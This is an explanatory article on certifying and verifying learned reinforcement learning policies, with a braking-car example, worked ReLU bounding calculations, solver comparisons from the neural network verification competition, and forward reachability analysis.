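# Verification and explanation certificates for learned reinforcement learning policies

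## What a certificate for a learned policy says

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives information about its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. The result is a policy, a function from what the agent observes to what it does next, which today is usually a neural network. Developers mostly judge a policy by its average score over test runs, but an average reveals little about rare failures. A driving policy that crashes once in 100,000 trips scores almost the same as one that never crashes. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that testing alone cannot rule out such failures. This is the usual argument for trying to prove something about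 the policy instead.

A certificate for a policy consists of a stated property, the assumptions the property depends on, and evidence that a separate procedure can check. An explanation instead describes what a particular decision depended on. An explanation certificate combines an explanation with a checkable statement of where and how well the explanation holds.

### A car that must brake

Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. Its state is a pair of numbers, the distance $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$. Cai, Fan and Bak used such a car as a test problem in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), and the numbers here come from the version in Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Every 0.05 seconds the policy picks a braking command $u$ between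 0 and 1, and the state changes to

$$d' = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u).$$

The policy that controls the car's braking is a small network with two layers of 400 and 300 units. Starting distances run from 0 to 60 metres and starting speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. The car slows by 2.53 m/s² when it coasts and by 7.93 m/s² under full braking. From 30 metres and 20 m/s, one step of full braking leads to 29 metres and about 19.6 m/s. Even under full braking, the car needs about 26 metres to stop from 20 m/s and more than 57 metres from 30 m/s. No policy can therefore be safe from every starting state, and a certificate has to specify which ones it covers.

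The standard formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. In the braking example, each state and action lead to a single next state with probability 1; on a wet road, several next states would be possible.

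Fixing the policy removes the choice of action and turns the decision process into a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by itself. This system is the closed loop of policy and environment, in which each action affects the next observation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) illustrates the term with cruise control. A closed-loop controller responds to hills and wind, while an open-loop one holds the accelerator in one position regardless of conditions. Verification researchers also use "open loop" to mean analyzing a network in isolation from its environment, as in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026).

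### When the policy does not receive the state

Real cars have only an estimate of the distance. In the benchmark, a front camera produces a 32-by-32-pixel image, one network estimates the distance from it, and the braking network uses that estimate and the true speed. The image depends on lighting and weather as well as distance, so two different distances may produce nearly the same image. This is called partial observability, meaning that the observation does not determine the state.

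An encoder is a network that turns an image into a short vector, called a latent state. The benchmark's latent state is unusually easy to interpret because it is a single number that estimates a distance. Most encoders produce vectors whose entries have no such meaning. A world model is a learned model that predicts or renders what the environment will show, given states and actions. Akinwande and colleagues trained one that takes the distance, the speed and the sun's altitude, and renders the frame the camera would produce. A verifier needs such a model because nobody can write down a formula for the camera's image.

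If a van passes between the car and the obstacle for half a second, the frame shows the van. An obstacle 15 metres ahead and an empty road behind the van then give the same picture but require different commands, and a policy that looks only at the current frame has to treat them alike. A recurrent policy avoids this by carrying a memory vector, the hidden state, from one step to the next. In theory, the ideal memory is an "information state", which is computed from the history and holds everything relevant to the next decision. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses an information state in place of the true state in test problems with partial observability, so that the optimal policy uses only information the learner could have. A trained hidden state may come close to this ideal, but the training procedure does not guarantee it.

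### The parts of a certificate

For the braking car, a complete certificate would contain the following.

- The property: the distance stays above zero, and the speed falls to zero within 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. Engineers often write such requirements in a temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.
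- The assumed environment: the two update equations with their constants, no disturbance from wind or road, and the world model in place of the camera.
- The admitted inputs: a set of starting states, and a range for whatever the policy does not control. In the benchmark this is a sun altitude anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees, free to change at every step. For a recurrent policy the hidden states that the memory may hold belong here too.
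- The evidence: for instance, for each small cell of starting states, bounds on where the car can be at every later step.
- The checker: a procedure, preferably a short and simple one, that confirms the evidence without repeating the search that found it.

Most published results are weakest on the last of these. Evidence that a property fails is easy to check by running the offending input through the network. Evidence that no such input exists is harder to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) argues against simply trusting the verifier, because these programs are complicated enough to contain bugs and they calculate with rounded numbers. It uses a verifier that also writes out a proof. The proof is a tree that copies the verifier's case distinctions, and each leaf has a list of coefficients from which a small checker can derive a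 contradiction. Such proofs get very large, and the paper is mainly about shrinking them. Its best method removes between 37% and 82% of the proof on average, depending on the benchmark. Common practice is less strict. When two tools disagree in the annual competition for neural network verifiers, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, or the judges accept the other verdict (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds hold despite rounding errors in the software library they use.

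Some authors use "certificate" more narrowly. For Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, a certificate is a function on the states that satisfies a proof rule, a set of conditions from which the property follows. The braking car has a very simple one, its speed. Whatever the policy does, the speed drops by at least 0.1265 m/s per step, so a car that starts at 30 m/s or less stops within 238 steps, exactly the benchmark's time limit. This settles half of the property for every possible policy without a look at the network. It does not show on which side of the obstacle the car stops, and there the network matters. (In learning theory "policy certificate" has yet another use, which Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Policy Certificates* and which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retains: a bound, issued during training,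 on the return of the current policy or on how far it falls short of the best one.)

### One decision, a trajectory, an unlimited future

Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether a method is formal or probabilistic, whether it covers one step or several, and how strong a guarantee it gives. The second distinction most affects how useful a certificate is.

A property of one decision concerns the network alone, so checking it requires no model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues define such a property by a set $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of unwanted outputs; the policy $f$ violates it if some $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$ has $f(x)$ in $\mathcal{Y}$. For the car, $\mathcal{X}$ might contain all distance estimates between 19 and 21 metres at 15 m/s, and $\mathcal{Y}$ all commands below 0.8. A property of a trajectory concerns the closed loop for a fixed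 number of steps, like the 238 steps above, so the analysis must include the environment. A property of an unlimited future must hold at every step, as when the car follows another vehicle through traffic and must never come closer than two metres. Calculating forward for a finite number of steps cannot prove this, so the proof needs another method, such as a barrier function whose value cannot cross zero under the closed loop.

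Marzari and colleagues group the last two as "multi-step". Most methods in the field analyse a single decision, and their comparison table lists only three multi-step ones. Multi-step verification also has no standard benchmarks yet, so its methods are hard to compare.

### Sound, complete and probabilistic results

A verifier can return "proved", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a property that is false in the model it analyses, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "violated". The competition's scoring favours soundness over completeness. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

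Most sound verifiers are incomplete at first, because they replace the set of possible outputs with a larger and simpler one, called an over-approximation. Suppose that for all admitted distances the true braking command lies between 0.93 and 1, but the verifier can only establish that it lies between 0.82 and 1. The verifier can then prove "at least 0.8" but not "at least 0.9", although both are true. The usual remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into pieces, for example by halving the range of distances, and bounds each piece separately. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) describes how this restores completeness for a network. It can take a very long time, however, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

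Soundness is always relative to the model. If the world model renders a foggy evening incorrectly, a sound proof may not hold for the real car. Akinwande and colleagues state that nothing formally links their rendered frames to real camera images, and they measure the resemblance only on simulated images.

A probabilistic guarantee may bound how often the property fails, or hold only with a given confidence because it rests on samples, and it often does both. If 3,000 independent test runs end without a crash, the crash rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The 0.1% is a bound on the car's crash rate, and the 95% allows for an unlucky sample. Both figures apply only to the mix of starting states and weather from which the test runs came.

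Sampling has a harder limit when the time horizon is infinite. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, consider a system with three states. At each step in the middle state, it moves to the goal with a tiny probability and otherwise stays where it is, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. But until that move appears in the data, the system looks exactly like one that can never reach the goal. If the move has a probability of one in a million, it takes about three million samples to observe it with 95% probability. The probability could be smaller still, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. Knowing a positive lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities solves this problem. The bound is an assumption about the environment, so the certificate should state it.

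### Why safe steps do not add up to a safe trajectory

Certifying every decision does not prove that the whole drive is safe. Suppose the braking car's policy brakes fully from 20 m/s, and a proof shows that, in every state, a sensor error of half a metre lowers the command by at most 0.1. If the error occurs at every step, the car brakes at 7.39 m/s² instead of 7.93, and its stopping distance grows by almost two metres. A car that would have stopped one metre short now hits the obstacle, even though every step satisfies its certificate. A crash can also happen without a sensor error. At 20 m/s and 10 metres from the obstacle, full braking is the right decision, but the car cannot stop in time.

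Certificates for single steps are easier to combine when the policy chooses from a short list of discrete actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) observes that if a perturbation does not change the action, it does not change the next state either, so certificates for successive steps can be joined along a run. After the first step without a certificate, the analysis has to follow every action that remains possible. The joined certificates also cover only that run. Even for the video game Pong, where every step of the tested runs had a certificate, the paper does not claim robustness from an arbitrary start. The argument fails for continuous actions, such as a braking command, because almost any perturbation changes the action a little. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*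 (2023) raises the same problem for step-wise certification in general, which gives no guarantee once the effects of an attack accumulate.

Certifying a policy is also harder when an adversary can watch the agent. A well-known certificate for image classifiers works by adding random noise to the input. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows with a two-step example that this certificate does not carry over directly. The agent's first action can reveal something about the noise it received, and the adversary can use that to choose the second perturbation. The noise then no longer has the distribution that the proof assumes.

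Analysing the whole trajectory at once avoids these gaps but can take far more computation. Landers and Doryab note that verifying $t$ successive calls of a network with $n$ units amounts to verifying one network with $t \cdot n$ units, which raises the worst-case effort from $2^n$ to $2^{t \cdot n}$. The braking network has 700 units in its two layers, so 238 steps amount to 166,600 units, not counting the network that reads the camera.

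### What an explanation adds

Even with a proof that the car stops, an engineer may want to know why it braked so late on a particular morning. The certificate does not contain the answer, because it could hold both for a policy that reacts to the obstacle and for one that reacts to the obstacle's shadow. An explanation is meant to identify which of the two the policy reacts to.

Many explanations are counterfactual. They state what would have happened, or what the policy would have decided, if one thing had been different and the rest the same. In reinforcement learning, the word "counterfactual" covers two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which different input would have changed the action. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) lists several versions of this question, in which the difference may be in a feature of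 the state, the agent's goal or an event. For example, if the car's policy braked lightly when the obstacle was 25 metres away, how much closer would the obstacle have had to be for it to brake hard? Answering this requires only the policy, and anyone can test a proposed answer by running the network on the changed input. Showing that no smaller change would have had the same effect requires a proof that covers all smaller changes, which is the same problem that verification faces.

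The other question is what would have happened if the policy had acted differently. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) takes a recorded episode and searches for the sequence of actions that would have given the best outcome on average while differing from the recorded sequence in at most $k$ places. An example is whether the car would have stopped in time if it had braked half a second earlier in the same conditions. Answering this requires a model of the environment and an assumption about which chance events would have stayed the same, neither of which the policy provides. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also distinguishes the two questions and addresses the second for continuous actions, such as braking commands.

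Both kinds of explanation have a limited record so far. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactuals to reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

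## Proving what the network does at one decision

A property of one decision holds if no input in the admitted set $\mathcal{X}$ produces an output in the forbidden set $\mathcal{Y}$. Because such a property concerns only the network, verifiers written for image classifiers also work on policies. Marzari and colleagues use the example of a robot that scores three actions (forward, left and right) and takes the highest-scoring one. The robot must not choose forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, so $\mathcal{X}$ contains the sensor readings for this situation, with a tolerance for noise, and $\mathcal{Y}$ contains all outputs in which forward scores highest. Such a property can be expressed as a single number, a safety margin. For the robot, this is the better of the other two scores minus the score for forward, and the property holds if the margin is positive for every input in $\mathcal{X}$.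 For the braking car, the margin could be the command minus 0.8.

Verification is difficult because each unit applies a nonlinear function. Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which takes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and returns $\max(0, z)$. The unit is active when $z$ is positive and inactive otherwise. If it were known which units were active, the network would be a linear function and its smallest margin would be easy to compute. But $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive units.

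A network with one input and two units is enough to compare the methods. Let $x$ be a sensor reading scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let the margin be

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.6.$$

The margin falls from 0.6 at $x=0$ to 0.1 at $x=0.5$ and rises back to 0.6 at $x=1$. It is never below 0.1, so the property is true. A plot would be enough to show this here, but nobody can plot the margin of a policy with dozens of inputs.

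### Exact solvers

An exact solver receives the network, the input set and the negation of the property, and searches for an input that satisfies all three. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers do this by combining a search over logical cases with arithmetic. In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always active because $x$ is never negative, so only $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ needs to be split into cases. When it is inactive, $x$ is at most 0.5 and the margin is $0.6 - x$. When it is active, $x$ is at least 0.5 and the margin is $x - 0.4$. The margin is positive in both cases.

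Mixed-integer programming expresses the same cases through a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the constraints

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta)$$

hold exactly when $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Setting $\delta = 0$ forces $y$ to be 0, and setting $\delta = 1$ forces it to equal $z$. A general-purpose optimizer can then minimize the margin. Both encodings always lead to a verdict in principle. In practice the solver may run out of time, and then the result is "unknown".

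*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduces the number of cases by postponing the splits. Its algorithm extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the input and one for the output, and at first allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if five repairs of that ReLU have not resolved it. During the search it also tightens the bounds on every variable, and a ReLU whose input must be positive, or must be negative, needs no split. In the experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

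The networks in those experiments came from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that is still a standard test problem. Its designers computed good advisories by solving a partially observable decision process and stored them in a table of more than 2 GB. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. These networks form a policy, although they were trained on the table and not by trial and error. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input, and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network is used.

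One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in 394,517 seconds, or about two hours and 40 minutes per network, and ran out of time on the other four. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory then, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The networks are strongly biased towards their previous advisory, and the researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable and the fault was in the specification.

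General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, two SMT solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and the optimizer Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Reluplex is fast partly because it uses rounded arithmetic. It checks the accumulated error regularly, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, also handles convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

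### Bounds on the output

A verifier can also avoid the case distinctions by computing an over-approximation of the possible outputs. The simplest way is to propagate intervals. The verifier starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and computes limits for each unit, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, it combines whichever ends of the input intervals give the smallest and largest totals, and for a ReLU it applies the function to both ends.

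In the example, $2x-1$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ lies between 0 and 1, as does $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. These bounds put the margin between $0 - 1 + 0.6 = -0.4$ and $1 - 0 + 0.6 = 1.6$, but its true range is 0.1 to 0.6. The interval is too wide because its lower end combines $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ at a small $x$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 1$, and no single input gives both values. Landers and Doryab identify this as the general weakness of intervals, which don't record how quantities depend on each other.

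If an over-approximation does not overlap the forbidden region, the property holds, because the over-approximation contains every true output. If they overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce any of the outputs in the overlap. The interval from $-0.4$ to 1.6 overlaps the forbidden margins in this way. Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this setting as containment of the whole output set in the forbidden region. Containment proves a violation, but it requires every admitted input to fail, when one failing input is enough to violate the property. If the sets only partly overlap, a verifier has to produce a failing input to prove a violation.

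Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependencies that intervals lose. It replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line below it and another above it, and carries these lines through the network as functions of the input. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the line $\alpha z$ never lies above $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. In the example this gives

$$m(x) \;\ge\; \alpha(2x-1) - x + 0.6 \;=\; (2\alpha - 1)\,x + 0.6 - \alpha.$$

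The right-hand side is linear in $x$, so its minimum lies at one end of the range. With $\alpha = 0$ it is $0.6 - x$, which drops to $-0.4$ at $x = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ it is $x - 0.4$, which drops to $-0.4$ at $x = 0$, so neither choice improves on the interval bound. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is $0.1$ everywhere, which is the true minimum.

Verifiers therefore tune the slopes. In the example, the bound is $\alpha - 0.4$ for $\alpha$ below 0.5 and $0.6 - \alpha$ above it, so gradient ascent from any starting slope reaches the best value. Every slope the verifier tries gives a valid bound, so if it stops early, the bound may be looser but is still sound. This tuning is the "α" in α,β-CROWN, a verifier that tunes the slopes of all units together on a graphics processor. A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads its development. It came first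 in this year's competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

In larger networks, even the best slopes usually leave a gap between the bound and the true margin. For a unit whose input ranges from $l$ to $u$, the upper line lies as much as $-ul/(u-l)$ above the ReLU, or 0.5 when the range is $-1$ to 1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and a slope that helps with one unit may hurt with another. The bound can then be negative even though the true margin is positive, and the result is again "unknown".

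### Splitting the problem

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier can use branch and bound, which takes a bounding method and a rule for choosing splits. It returns a proof once every piece has a positive bound, or a counterexample if it finds one.

One option is to split the range of an input. With intervals alone, halving the range in the example at $x = 0.5$ proves the property on the left half, where the bound becomes 0.1, but the right half still has a bound of $-0.4$. Three further halvings finish the proof with five pieces, the narrowest next to the minimum at $x = 0.5$. A smaller margin would require more splitting. If the true minimum were 0.001, the piece just to the right of 0.5 would have to be narrower than 0.001. The number of inputs affects the work even more. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 pieces, but halving every input of a small colour image gives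 $2^{3072}$.

The other option is to split a unit into its active and inactive cases, as an exact solver does. The bounding method must then use the new information. In the active case of the example the margin is $x - 0.4$, and its minimum over the whole range is still $-0.4$ unless the verifier takes into account that $2x - 1$ is at least 0. Since $2x-1$ is not negative in this case, subtracting $\beta(2x-1)$ with a positive $\beta$ can only lower the margin, so

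$$m(x) \;\ge\; x - 0.4 - \beta(2x - 1).$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, this equals 0.1 for every $x$. The multiplier $\beta$ is the "β" in α,β-CROWN. The verifier tunes it the same way it tunes the slopes, and can process many pieces at once on the graphics processor without solving a separate linear program for each. Some tools use both kinds of split. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small networks and units for large ones.

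The competition results show how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and computes bounds with tuned slopes, but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each proved all 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47 properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on policies for several control tasks with noisy sensor readings. As the number of properties grew, tools based on bounds consistently outperformed exact solvers.

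### Where the policy fails

A counterexample is a single failing input, but a developer who wants to retrain the policy or add a safeguard needs to know the size of the failing region. Preimage analysis computes this region, the set of all inputs in $\mathcal{X}$ that lead to a forbidden output. If the specification for the small network requires a margin of at least 0.3, the network fails exactly when $x$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, which is 40% of its inputs.

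The lines from the relaxation can locate this region. With $\alpha = 0$ the margin is at least $0.6 - x$, so it can be below 0.3 only if $x$ exceeds 0.3. With $\alpha = 1$ it is at least $x - 0.4$, so it can be below 0.3 only if $x$ is less than 0.7. Together the bounds give $0.3 < x < 0.7$, which is exactly the failing region. In a realistic network, lower bounds like these give an outer approximation, which contains all failures and some safe inputs, so every input outside it is safe. Upper bounds on the margin give an inner approximation, which contains only failures but may omit some, so inputs outside it may still be unsafe. An inner approximation is useful for finding regions where the policy needs repair.

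Exact methods describe the failing region as a union of polytopes, which are pieces with flat sides, and can run out of memory when there are too many pieces. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues, the exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS, a system for avoiding collisions by climbing or descending. PREMAP, which refines linear bounds by splitting, covered 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds. Two other methods, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, combine bounds with random sampling and accept a small error. The table gives each method's coverage of the failing region, running time and error, which is always zero for PREMAP.

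| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s, error 0.02% | 90.5% in 0.3 s, error 0.06% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 75.5% in 32.4 s | 76.5% in 2 s, error 0.27% | 76.8% in 4.5 s, error 0.3% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 75.1% in 85.4 s | 76.5% in 12.2 s, error 0.5% | 75.6% in 59 s, error 0.3% |
| Dubin's rejoin (joining a formation in flight) | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s, error 0.3% | 90.1% in 66 s, error 0.3% |

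Many coverages are just above 75% or 90%, probably because the runs stopped once they reached a target, so the running times are more informative. Sampling was faster everywhere, but the speedup varied widely. RF-ProVe was about 40 times as fast as PREMAP on VCAS but only about 1.4 times as fast on LunarLander. All of these policies are fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a few actions, and CartPole and LunarLander have only four and eight inputs. Even there, the faster methods left up to a quarter of the failing region uncovered.

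### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as a large family of search problems for which no known method is always fast. The best-known of these is satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true.

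A small construction shows the connection. An input of 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". For the condition "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$ returns 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network can add up one such unit per condition, and the total is 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. To exclude inputs such as 0.5, a second output sums $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ over all inputs. This expression, made from the two units of the worked example, is 0 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and positive in between, so any total above 0 is rejected. Both totals can be 0 at once exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

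NP-completeness concerns the worst case and does not imply that typical networks are hard to verify. One benchmark in the competition consists of 100 formulas encoded as networks with a single hidden layer and up to 100 inputs. Four tools answered all 100 correctly.

Computing the exact failing region is harder still. Marzari and colleagues describe it as #P-hard ("sharp P"), which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a formula. Counting solutions is never easier than deciding whether one exists, since a count above zero means that one does, and it is sometimes much harder. For example, if every condition in a formula mentions only two variables, a computer can quickly find a solution or show that there is none, but no fast method is known for counting the solutions. For a policy, counting solutions corresponds to measuring the size of the failing region, so practical methods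 approximate it.

### Which networks current tools can handle

Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered the annual competition in 2025, when it had 25 sets of problems. In July 2026, it had 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Some of its results, which Ladner and colleagues list in full, show how size and architecture matter.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
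|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Image generator with a distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
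| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18. The traffic sign classifiers are about a hundredth the size of VGG-16, but all 36 results for them are counterexamples rather than proofs. The results also depend on how each benchmark's problems were chosen. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, removed the images that a basic linear relaxation could already handle. Tests on six image classifiers trained to be robust and easy to verify give a better impression of overall coverage. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to reach a verdict on only 5% of 60,000 images.

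Many policies are at the easy end of this range because they have few inputs and a small network. The braking network from the car example has two inputs and about 120,000 parameters. The taxiing controller is closer to a policy that uses a camera, because it steers an aircraft using images. The benchmark connects it to a generator that renders each image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings, so the verifier searches four dimensions instead of thousands of pixels. As with the world model for the braking car, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

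Attention, the core mechanism of transformers, is still difficult to verify. It multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and normalizes the result with exponential functions. Splitting a ReLU's input range once makes it exactly linear on each piece, but products and exponentials stay curved however finely the range is split. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and the designers replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. The perturbations were at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties within the 100 seconds allowed for each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result is hard to trust. The designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof would probably have gone unnoticed, and ten of ACT's answers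 on other benchmarks were penalized.

Other tools also made mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck came second with none, although its two developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months. That record is reassuring, but it covers only cases in which another tool could show a mistake. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, requiring tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

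## Computing every trajectory a policy can produce, from known states to camera images

To prove that a policy is safe over a whole trajectory, a verifier has to combine bounds on the policy's decisions with the equations of motion. The standard method is forward reachability analysis. It starts from a set of states, bounds the actions the policy can take anywhere in that set, and uses the dynamics to compute a new set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the process from the new set. If none of the sets, including the first, contains an unsafe state, every trajectory from the starting set is safe through the last step computed.

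Suppose for now that the braking car's policy receives the true distance and speed. Take a starting box with distances from 30 to 30.6 metres and speeds from 19.8 to 20.1 m/s, and suppose a network verifier has shown that the braking command lies between 0.9 and 1 everywhere in it. After one step, the nearest and fastest car is at $30 - 0.05 \cdot 20.1 = 28.995$ metres, and the farthest and slowest is at $30.6 - 0.05 \cdot 19.8 = 29.61$ metres. To bound the speed, the verifier combines the slowest car with the strongest braking and the fastest car with the weakest:

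$$v' \in [\,19.8 - 0.05 \cdot 7.93,\;\; 20.1 - 0.05 \cdot 7.39\,] = [\,19.4035,\; 19.7305\,].$$

These two intervals form the box for the second step. The speed interval has grown from 0.3 to 0.327 m/s.

### Why the bounds grow

This growth may be an artefact of the method. Suppose the policy brakes harder the faster the car goes, with the command rising linearly from 0.9 at 19.8 m/s to 1 at 20.1 m/s. The true speeds after one step then lie between 19.4305 and 19.7035 m/s. This interval is 9% narrower than the starting one, but the computed interval is 9% wider because the box pairs every speed with every command. Cai, Fan and Bak call this kind of imprecision one-step error in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*.

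Such errors compound, because each step starts from the enlarged set. If these errors widen the set by 1% per step, then after the benchmark's 238 steps it is $1.01^{238} \approx 10.7$ times too wide, and an uncertainty of 0.6 metres becomes 6.4 metres. At 5% per step, the set is more than 100,000 times too wide.

Rounding adds to the problem. Some methods divide the state space into a grid and round each new set outwards to whole cells, so that they have to analyse each cell only once. In the braking benchmark, each cell measures 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. A car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s stops within three steps, even without braking. But after the first step, rounding raises its possible speed back to 0.3 m/s and extends its possible positions by a whole cell. This repeats until the computed set reaches the obstacle. With one-step analysis, Cai, Fan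 and Bak could not prove any of the benchmark's cells safe.

### Splitting, unrolling and working backwards

One remedy is to split the starting set, as verifiers split the inputs for a single decision. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, halving each variable's range just once gives 4,096 pieces.

A verifier can also split the set of states partway through a trajectory. CLIPPER, the tool Akinwande and colleagues present in *Closing the Loop*, puts linear bounds on the nonlinear parts of the dynamics, much as network verifiers do with ReLUs. It can then treat the policy and dynamics across all steps as one large network, and split either a unit of the policy or the set of states at any step. In a test on two systems, using 96 pieces for each, splitting at both the start and intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting set.

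Another remedy, called symbolic analysis or unrolling, is to postpone the conversion to a box. The verifier expresses its bounds for several steps as linear functions of the starting state, which preserves the link between speed and command. In the example above, the new speed is $0.91v$ plus a constant. If this held for 20 steps, the true interval would shrink to 15% of its width ($0.91^{20}$). Symbolic analysis would compute that interval exactly, while the step-by-step box would grow to 5.6 times its width ($1.09^{20}$). The drawback is that the unrolled problem grows with each step, because it contains one copy of the policy per step. CLIPPER therefore uses boxes by default and tightens symbolically only the steps where the check fails.

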